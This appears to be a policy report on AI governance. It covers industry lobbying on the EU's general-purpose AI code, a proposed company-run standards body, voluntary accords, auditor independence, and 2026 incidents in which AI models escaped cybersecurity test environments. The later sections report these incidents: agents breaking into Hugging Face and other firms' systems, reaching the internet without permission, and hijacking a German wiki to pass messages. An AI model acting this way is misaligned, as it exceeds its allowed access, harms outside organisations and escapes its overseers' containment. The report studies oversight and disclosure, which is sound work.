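Google and Microsoft used identical words in their lobbying papers to ask the drafters to move discrimination to the list of optional risks, and the drafters did so in the third draft. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters as saying that the rest of the AI Act and other laws, including the EU's data protection law, dealt with the optional risks better. CDT replied that these laws do not cover all the risks that general-purpose models pose. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI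 Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The timing fits the campaigners' claim that lobbying caused the change, but does not prove it. The identical wording shows that the two companies used a common text, perhaps from a trade association, but that doesn't mean the drafters acted on it, and the papers went to national governments. The drafters could have reached the same result from the AI Act's narrow definition of systemic risk, since older and weaker models discriminate too. An investigator would need all the comments on the second draft and the drafters' notes to settle the question. If academics with no ties to the companies had made the same request, for example, the case for lobbying would be weaker.

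The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) still ranks systemic risks, though not explicitly. It names four risks that providers must always assess, and mentions non-discrimination only among the examples that they must draw on when looking for others. A provider can therefore consider discrimination and conclude that it is not a systemic risk. This is still a gain for critics of the third draft, which had listed discrimination only for "potential consideration". Torchio and Goodger welcomed the final Code because, in their view, it no longer ranks systemic risks. They also state that the second draft had made discrimination optional, but that draft put it on the mandatory list.

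### External evaluators stay

Companies also opposed the duty to have outside experts test their models, but most of it survived. According to the second draft by Oliver and colleagues, providers in particular argued that external evaluation was still immature, that outside tests could be onerous, and that a strict duty might become a requirement for approval before release. Other respondents wanted mandatory tests before every release.

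The drafters compromised by requiring an outside assessor only if a provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The provider could reject the assessor's conclusions as long as it recorded its disagreement. The drafters acknowledged that they had changed the text to address providers' concerns, so provider influence is certain here.

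Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that some trade bodies still called external risk assessments "burdensome" after the third draft. The final Code nevertheless requires independent external evaluation unless one of two exemptions applies.

The first exemption covers a model that is at least as safe as one the provider has already assessed. The new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios, score more than negligibly higher than the old one on relevant tests, or differ in any known way that materially increases the risk. A new flagship model that is much better at biology would therefore need outside testing for biological risk.

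The second exemption applies if a provider searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption addresses the industry's complaint about a shortage of evaluators, but a provider could exploit it by setting security conditions that only a few organisations can meet and then reporting that nobody qualified. The AI Office should ask each provider that uses this exemption who applied and why it turned them down.

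The independence requirement for assessors became weaker after the second draft, which required enough independence from the provider, including conflict-of-interest policies. The final chapter still calls the evaluators "independent", but its list of qualifications covers only expertise, information security and confidentiality.

### The whistleblowing commitment disappears

The second draft had a separate commitment on whistleblowing. Companies with more than 50 employees would set up confidential channels for reporting concerns, acknowledge each report within seven days and respond within three months. The drafters expanded this text because various stakeholders had asked for more detail.

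The final Code has no such commitment. It deals with the subject in a measure on a "healthy risk culture" and leaves companies' duties under the EU's whistleblower directive unchanged. The deletion therefore matters less legally than it seems to, but it may have deprived the AI Office of some useful evidence. The second draft suggested, as one indicator, a record of the AI-related reports a company had received, sorted by type of concern.

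Blaming this deletion on lobbying would be a guess. Torchio and Goodger criticise the deletion but do not identify anyone who asked for it, and Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation before the final text appeared. The final Code also lacks explanatory notes like those that accompanied changes in the second draft.

### Four routes to capture

A company can get what it wants without regulatory capture. The drafters were probably right to drop the rule about internal documents, whoever suggested it. A change deserves more suspicion if the drafters give no reason for it, or if their reason depends on a claim that only the companies could check.

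To study how capture happens, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and nine described information management. The study covered US policy and collected opinions, so it is more useful for identifying what to look for than for measuring how often companies succeed. Four routes are relevant to the Code.

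Companies can influence which question a drafting body tries to answer. In early 2025 Meta called the Code's second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that it went beyond the AI Act. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU began to judge the Code's success by whether large companies signed it. If drafters think that way, they will consider what companies will accept before considering which rules the risks require.

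A provider can mislead the people writing safety rules without lying, by choosing which examples to share. Suppose it tells a private workshop that an external test would take six months, based on its slowest example. An outside tester who has done the same work in six weeks can't correct that estimate without seeing the minutes.

An official who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to offend it, and one recruited from a developer may share its assumptions. The published complaints about the Code concern contractors rather than officials who changed jobs, so there is little evidence of influence through staff movement. The ties of Wavestone and Intellera raise a similar problem, since a consultancy may hesitate to upset a client it hopes to keep.

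A regulator without enough technical staff has to accept a company's word about what is feasible. Torchio and Goodger urged the AI Office to hire more technical experts and noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had 250 employees. The Code's drafters were less dependent on companies' expertise than most, because several of them were AI researchers. But they worked on the Code for less than a year, and the AI Office has to enforce it for much longer.

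### Who signed

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code by early August 2025, and Google had committed to signing, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development of advanced models in Europe. The leading Chinese developers had not signed when the Taskforce started work.

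xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered the Code's copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

Meta's position seems to have shifted during the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati state that the company announced in February 2025, months before a final text existed, that it would not sign. But the day after the final Code was published, Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that Meta had not yet decided. The February announcement may have been partly a bargaining position. If so, the concessions in the third draft and the final Code were not enough to persuade Meta to sign.

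The concessions may have mattered more to Google and Microsoft, which lobbied against the discrimination provision and later signed. But they had other reasons to sign. The Code gives companies a simpler way to show compliance, and the AI Office promised signatories a more lenient first year.

Copyright may have been a bigger obstacle to signatures than safety. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter is consistent with this. Before weakening safety rules to attract signatures, drafters should find out whether those rules are keeping companies from signing.

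### Safeguards and what they cost

A drafting body can keep separate meetings with companies and still limit the ways they can be abused.

| Safeguard | What it would have changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish minutes of company meetings within a week, without confidential details | Other participants could have challenged providers' claims before the next draft | Companies may speak less frankly, and someone has to edit the minutes |
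| Record who asked for each major change, and why the drafters accepted or rejected it | Outsiders could have seen who wanted the whistleblowing commitment removed | Drafters' time |
| Give civil society a workshop in every round | Rights groups would have met the chairs before the third draft | Several more days of meetings for unpaid or busy experts |
| Send each text to everyone at the same time | No company could have negotiated over a version that others had not seen | More public pressure over unfinished wording |
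| Exclude contractors that earn money from the companies concerned | Nobody with a provider as a client would have summarised the comments | Fewer bidders, and perhaps a higher price |
| Have neutral experts check claims that a rule is unworkable | The AI Office could have counted how many qualified evaluators existed | Specialist staff and a few weeks' delay |

The record of changes would probably bring the most benefit for the effort, because the drafters had already done part of the work in the second draft's explanatory notes. If a new draft contained 100 major changes and each entry took an hour, 13 drafters sharing the work would each spend less than eight hours on it. The notes should continue through the final text, since participants have no chance to respond to the last changes.

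Smaller organisations also need money to use the access they get. Suppose the Commission had paid for a half-time specialist at each of 20 civil-society groups for the ten months of drafting. At a full-time cost of €60,000 a year, the bill would have been €500,000:

20 × 0.5 × €60,000 × 10/12 = €500,000.

Public money could make these groups dependent on the Commission, so a separate body should choose the recipients.

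To guard against companies threatening to walk away, a regulator should announce at the start that it will write its own rules if the drafting fails, and assign staff to prepare them. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission can give the Code general validity even if companies refuse to sign. Companies must also comply with the AI Act in any case. Preparing a second text is expensive, and the regulator may pay for work it never uses. But without a credible alternative, companies have more leverage than the drafters, who need their signatures.

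## Standards bodies founded by the companies themselves

The drafters of the EU's Code could rely on a law that binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. Congress has passed no comparable law on advanced AI, and three leading US developers plan to set safety standards through a body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Companies have also made voluntary promises alongside governments in the White House Accord and the Paris Call. All three arrangements leave open who would discover a broken promise and what would happen next.

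### How the plan developed

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for the most advanced AI. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has also called for a US-led forum to set standards. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already talking privately before Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

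The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House had also told the companies to find consensus within the industry before the government got involved. They decided to go ahead alone. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

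In early December the Authority was still best regarded as a plan, though some accounts treat it as if it already exists. OpenAI's statement mentioned only work on a standards body. The detailed press reports, which rely on unnamed sources, describe a tentative name and a search for a chief executive. A company that wants to join should wait for a charter, a board and published terms of membership.

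### What the Authority would do

The fullest public account of the proposed tasks is Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarises The Information's report. The Authority would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
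- set qualifications for the independent auditors who assess models and developers.

The third task could be very useful. If a developer promises to test each new model for dangerous biological skills, it could keep that promise with two days of testing on an early version. A common standard could specify which version the testers get, how long they have it, and whether they can switch off its safeguards. Outsiders could then tell whether the developer had kept its promise.

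The working group disagrees about whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some members think the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests advanced models, has too few resources to do so thoroughly. They may be right, but that is just as much a reason to give CAISI more money, and a testing team at the Authority would be examining the products of the companies that created it.

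The reports do not say who would pay for the Authority, how it would divide board seats, or which other developers could join. They do say that the working group has considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, as possible chief executives. The shortlist for chair included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg.

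Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it will be to avoid conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Beth Barnes runs METR, which tests models from some of the founding companies and might want to qualify as an auditor under the Authority's rules. Both know a great deal about testing and could reasonably advise on methods, but Christiano should stay out of decisions about OpenAI, and Barnes should not help decide which auditors qualify.

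### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

The companies have based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but it operates under a federal law and the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
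|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join | Voluntary, on terms the founders have not announced |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most changes | The Authority would set its own standards |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Candidates for chair, but no announced rule on seats |
| Funding | Mainly fees from more than 3,000 firms | Unannounced, though the founders would presumably pay at first |
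| Checks | Staff examine each firm at least once every four years | Outside organisations would test models, and the Authority might too |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No announced powers |
| Supervision | Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts | No government oversight |

The plan therefore resembles FINRA mainly in its industry funding, if the founders pay, and its use of industry expertise, but it lacks FINRA's power to compel companies. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation over system outages, misleading information and other failures. To escape by resigning its membership, Robinhood would have had to stop doing business as a broker. An AI developer that disliked a finding by the Authority could leave and keep selling its models.

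Even FINRA's design has not always prevented capture. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' own organisation, NASD, which later became part of FINRA, was supposed to police them. In 1996 the SEC, which oversaw NASD, censured it for failing to do so, and NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

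US law also limits how much power a private regulator can have without such a supervisor. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The Authority would have even less legal power, because no statute authorizes it. Its members could agree by contract to pay penalties or lose a certificate, but the contract would bind only companies that chose to sign.

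The small number of members would make even those penalties hard to use. If the three founders paid equal shares, expelling one would cost the Authority a third of its income. To reduce this pressure, the founders could pay several years' contributions in advance into a fund they cannot withdraw from. They would lose some flexibility, but the Authority's staff could criticise a founder without risking their salaries.

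### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report of the Authority's plan, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The Accord's four steps cover matters such as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies also promised to meet regularly. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

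The promises became more specific on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports these milestones from the White House's statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety.
- By the same date, it will announce a process for internal controls that monitor, among other things, whether models access digital systems in unexpected ways.
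- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Deadlines help because outsiders can check whether companies meet them. In February 2027, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor and the date of the committee's meeting. But each company hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, so it could meet every deadline with a weak auditor and undemanding standards. The milestones do not include publishing the auditor's findings.

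Companies had four weeks after the meeting to hire auditors, but the Authority that would set auditors' qualifications might not exist until 2027. The companies should therefore sign short first contracts, or include a clause that ends a contract if the auditor later fails to qualify.

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies made broader promises in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), at a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. Signatories say they want to prevent "cascading systemic risks", which is close to what systemic risk means in finance. The table shows what they promise and what they leave undecided.

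| Subject | Promise | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Signatories will work on information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, including for serious cyber and AI control incidents | Deadlines, recipients, and which incidents are serious |
| Testing | They will establish a common framework for evaluation, and developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who chooses the evaluators, what they may see, and whether a bad result delays a release |
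| Shutdown | Developers will have mechanisms to stop models under their control, including during training and internal use | When they must use them |
| Collective response | Rapid alert systems should help signatories respond together, and they will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help | Who would coordinate a response, and what each signatory would have to do |
| Publication | Signatories will publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Who runs the repository and who decides what is sensitive |

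The wording is weakest on early warning. Signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements but do not promise to report any particular event. If one developer's agents broke into another company's systems, as happened in July 2026, the developer could wait a month to warn anyone without clearly violating the commitment. The promise on shutdown is firmer, and it covers unreleased models, which can also cause damage but fall outside rules that apply only to released ones.

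Publication would be the easiest promise to check, because within a year anyone could see whether the repository exists and which signatories have contributed. Publication would also help smaller countries, whose governments rarely get to test advanced models themselves.

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch page, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. These three probably signed later, since the declaration remained open to new endorsements.

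The Canadian and Dutch pages both list Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only the Canadian page includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil-society signatories, among them SaferAI and LawZero, the non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio.

The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration when BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, covered it. Google and Meta had both signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make voluntary promises to at least one government. Microsoft signed the declaration in Paris but not the Accord. An alert system limited to the Paris signatories would leave out two of the largest developers and the two countries that produce most leading models.

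No new body will check compliance. Signatories leave oversight to "competent national authorities", with help from independent evaluators, so the strength of the checks depends on each country's law. In the EU, the AI Office can already demand information and fine companies. Elsewhere, the responsible authority may have no power over AI developers, or may not exist. The French host's version of the text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

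Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, supported the content but said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would never work without regulators to follow up. This may be too pessimistic about the signatories that already face such a regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed the EU's Code, which contains stricter rules on external evaluation. For them, the Paris promises add little in Europe but could bring similar practices to countries without such rules.

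### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers usually see a model shortly before its release, when a delay is expensive and the developer has already made most of the important decisions. In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedding independent evaluators in companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training, see tests that never appear in published summaries, and learn of near misses from the engineers involved. The evaluator might hear within a day that a model had tried to get out of its test environment, instead of reading about it months later. This would address a weakness of independent panels, which often do not know what to ask for.

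The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They work for the government and have a legal right of access, and the Commission limits how long they stay at one plant so they don't grow too close to its staff. An evaluator working at an AI developer's invitation has neither protection. The developer could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, or use a confidentiality agreement to keep the finding secret.

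The evaluator's contract therefore matters more than whether the evaluator works in the company's offices. It should let the evaluator see any model in training or internal use, report serious dangers to a regulator without the company's permission, and publish a summary that the company can correct but not veto. It should also require the company to explain publicly why it has dismissed an evaluator. The company can reasonably protect trade secrets and security details, provided an outsider settles disputes about what to remove.

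### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on this question comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) selected a random group, assigned its auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions.

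Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model might deceive its developers, so a similar reform might have a smaller effect. But auditors in the old system had the same problem as those hired by companies under the White House Accord, because the client chose and paid them and could replace them. The six signatories could pay into a common fund and let an independent organisation assign the auditors. They might object to an auditor they did not choose handling their secrets, but a limited right to reject auditors for security reasons would address that concern.

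SB 813, as California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could have used a model's certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given developers a reason to accept outside checks without forcing them to. But if a certifier had been careless, an injured person might have lost compensation. Certifiers competing for customers might also have been tempted to offer easy terms, so the scheme would have depended heavily on how readily the attorney general withdrew approval from lax ones.

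The 2025 text of AB 1405, by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it easier to notice that one auditor has approved several models that later failed, though being listed does not prove competence. Both bills went through several versions, so developers and auditors should check the final wording and legal status before relying on either.

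### Speed, expertise and self-interest

Companies can offer speed as well as their engineers' expertise. They can revise a testing standard within weeks when a model learns to recognise a test, while a public agency has to hire people with the necessary skills, consult and often wait for legislation. In September, Kitson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that Congress was unlikely to act on AI by the end of the year. If there would otherwise be no common standard for the next two years, an imperfect one from the companies could still help outside testers.

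Companies that write a standard can write it to suit themselves. In a US dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that published the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic pipes failed by 394 votes to 390. Steel makers argued that plastic pipes could give off toxic fumes in a fire, and AI companies might likewise make safety arguments for standards that serve their commercial interests.

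David Sacks's objection that fixed costs favour large firms applies even to rules written in good faith. If an audit costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Standards that apply only above a certain level of capability would spare most small firms. A small company with a very capable model is a harder case, because it may be as dangerous as a large company. Subsidising its tests with public money would be safer than exempting it.

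Critics also object to the lack of sanctions. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. Under its plan, standards could never be lowered once set. That would stop companies from lobbying to weaken them, but it could also preserve an outdated test that wastes testers' time. The regulator should be able to replace a test if it can show the new one is at least as protective.

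OpenAI's main reply is that safety is a shared interest. Kitson reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, compared the AI companies' cooperation with that of the aviation industry, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. The comparison supports sharing knowledge but not self-regulation, because a government agency certifies airlines' aircraft and can ground them, and independent public investigators examine their crashes.

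The companies have a stronger answer to the charge that they are avoiding government, since they asked for federal oversight before deciding to go ahead without it. Some of their representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for a lasting US framework and a stronger CAISI. It also supports Appia, an initiative to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. Lehane has said that OpenAI backs several bipartisan efforts in Congress.

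These positions are hard to reconcile with a simple wish to escape regulation, but a private body could still weaken the case for a public one if legislators concluded that the industry had solved the problem. The founders could use the Authority's charter to reduce that risk. It could give most board seats to people with no financial ties to AI companies, require the Authority to publish every finding that a member has broken a standard, and commit it to accept supervision by a federal agency as soon as Congress creates or authorises one.

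## Judging whether participation improves risk assessment and mitigation

A body can have a well-drafted charter and still not reduce the risks from AI. Company participation reduces risk only if a company shares evidence, the body changes its assessment, a developer changes a safeguard, and harm falls as a result. Most bodies report only on the start of this process, since meetings and documents are easy to count.

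Counting the warnings that companies share can greatly overstate the benefit of their participation. Suppose companies share 100 warnings in a year. If 40 of them change anyone's assessment, half of those lead to a new safeguard, and half of the new safeguards prevent some harm, then only 10 warnings made anyone safer. A body could double the number of warnings shared by encouraging trivial ones, without preventing any more harm.

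### What to measure

| Step | What to measure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A company shares evidence | Days between the company's discovery and its first message to the body, and whether the information was already public | The company was about to publish anyway, or a law required it to |
| The body changes its assessment | The difference between members' written estimates before and after they see the evidence | New public research came out at the same time |
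| A developer changes a safeguard | A dated change to a test, filter or safety framework, with the developer's recorded reason | The developer had already planned the change, or was reacting to bad press |
| Harm falls | Incidents per 1,000 tests or per million uses, found by the same search method each year | Investigators searched less, or the year was lucky |

Luck matters most in the last row because serious incidents are rare. If the industry has three a year on average, and they happen independently, it will have one or none in about 20% of years without any improvement in safety:

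e^−3 × (1 + 3) = 0.20.

An organiser who sees incidents fall from three to one should therefore wait for more years of data before claiming success. Until then, the middle two rows are the best place to look for an effect. They require little more than dated records, but the body has to start keeping these before it receives any evidence, because members asked later what they used to think will tend to misremember.

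### Did the Code raise practice or record it?

Evaluators cannot credit the Code of Practice with anything companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies, so the draft largely recorded practices that some leading developers already claimed to follow.

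The Code could still have raised standards at other companies. If five of 12 companies describe a measure, the Code may require something new of the other seven. Bringing the weakest companies up to the level of the best would be worthwhile even if the best changed nothing, because someone who wants help making a pathogen can choose the least protected model.

A passage that matches the Code is weak evidence of what a company does, though. A sentence about outside testing can cover the same subject as a measure in the Code but require much less, and Stelling and colleagues did not set out to judge legal compliance. It is also unclear whether companies influenced the Code or the Code influenced them, because a company could have added a promise to its framework expecting the Code to require it. Dating each passage would help, since a passage written before drafting began in September 2024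 cannot be a response to a draft.

The growth in safety frameworks raises the same difficulty. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, over half of them that year, according to a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The timing is consistent with the Code having influenced them, but many of the companies had already promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a framework.

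The content of the frameworks is a better test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

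The study came out five months after the final Code, so the low scores suggest that the Code had not yet greatly changed what companies publicly promise. But the study's criteria are stricter than the Code's, and the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2026. The researchers scored documents rather than conduct, and some of the researchers belong to SaferAI, a non-profit that advocates stronger risk management. Lily Stelling and Siméon Campos worked on both this study and the comparison with the Code, so the two are not fully independent.

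It finds that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks, the same company would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies could close much of this gap by adopting practices that others already use. The Frontier Model Forum's mandates include identifying best practices, so if the gap shrank more among its members than among other developers, that would be some evidence that the Forum works.

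Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without a clear justification. Weakening a commitment is sometimes reasonable, for example if a test turned out to measure nothing useful. Outsiders can judge whether a change was reasonable only if the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons. A forum could make this a condition of membership.

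Studies of whether companies keep their promises are rarer. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53% overall, but 17% for protecting model parameters against theft. The lower score shows how little of this security the public can verify. It probably understates the security itself, because some companies may protect their parameters well but disclose little about it.

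### The 2026 break-ins

By the end of July 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that the developers had meant to keep off the open internet. These similar failures happened within months of each other, so a prompt alert from one developer could have helped the others. The cases therefore show how well early warning worked.

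The table gives the delays. Where a source names only a month, it gives the shortest and longest possible delays. "Late July" is taken as 21–31 July.

| Company | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When others were told | From event to discovery | From discovery to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 8–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 12 days from the start | 1 day |
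| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | Affected organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | The public on 9 September, affected parties by then | 182–242 days | 9–39 days |
| Meta | Undisclosed | Late July | The public on 5 August | Unknown | 5–15 days |
| Google | May | Late July | The public on 18 September, affected companies and US authorities on undisclosed dates | 51–91 days | 49–59 days |

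OpenAI had reason to worry for longer than 12 days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test. The main attack began 11 days later.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and told law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, and three days later it connected the attack to its own models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation,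 it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three cases, which had gone undetected for up to three months. Neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

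This is the clearest AI example of shared evidence changing a safeguard. Press coverage and pressure from Congress might eventually have led Anthropic to search, but they explain less convincingly why it started within two days, and Anthropic credits the disclosure. However, Anthropic received the warning through a public announcement, which any company could have read without joining a body.

Most of the other cases (Anthropic's first three, Meta's and Google's) happened in tests run with Irregular, an Israeli testing company, after a configuration mistake left the tests connected to the internet. Irregular called Google's case the "same issue" that companies had already reported, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. If Anthropic had noticed the problem in April and told Irregular, it might have been fixed before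 Google's tests in May.

Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports that Irregular had also run a separate test in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website. Irregular therefore worked with all four developers and was in a better position than any of them to see the pattern. A forum that admits only developers would have excluded it. Any early-warning system should include testing companies and require them to tell every client when a fault found at one could affect the others.

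### Who decides what is worth reporting

Google made its case public only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google argued that the event did not warrant disclosure because its model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. (Despite Rediff's headline, Anthropic's fourth case happened about four months earlier.)

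Google's reasoning is defensible with regard to the victims, since Google told the three companies and federal authorities. But an outside panel also needs to know about intrusions that did no damage, because they show how often containment fails. The UN panel's brief on loss of control came out three days after Google's case became public, so the panel probably had no time to consider it.

OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour of this kind, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. Existing laws do not reliably require such disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it far from clear that the Hugging Face attack met the definitions. In the EU, the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market,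 as Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*.

OpenAI did file an EU incident report about another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The incident happened in the spring, and the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Publishing the filing date would reveal no trade secret, and without it outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI took to report the incident.

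US legislators have run into similar limits. A letter released by Representative Casar's office complains that Anthropic declined to provide some of the information members of Congress had requested, and asks for a complete timeline. In August, a letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

### Did the shared channels help?

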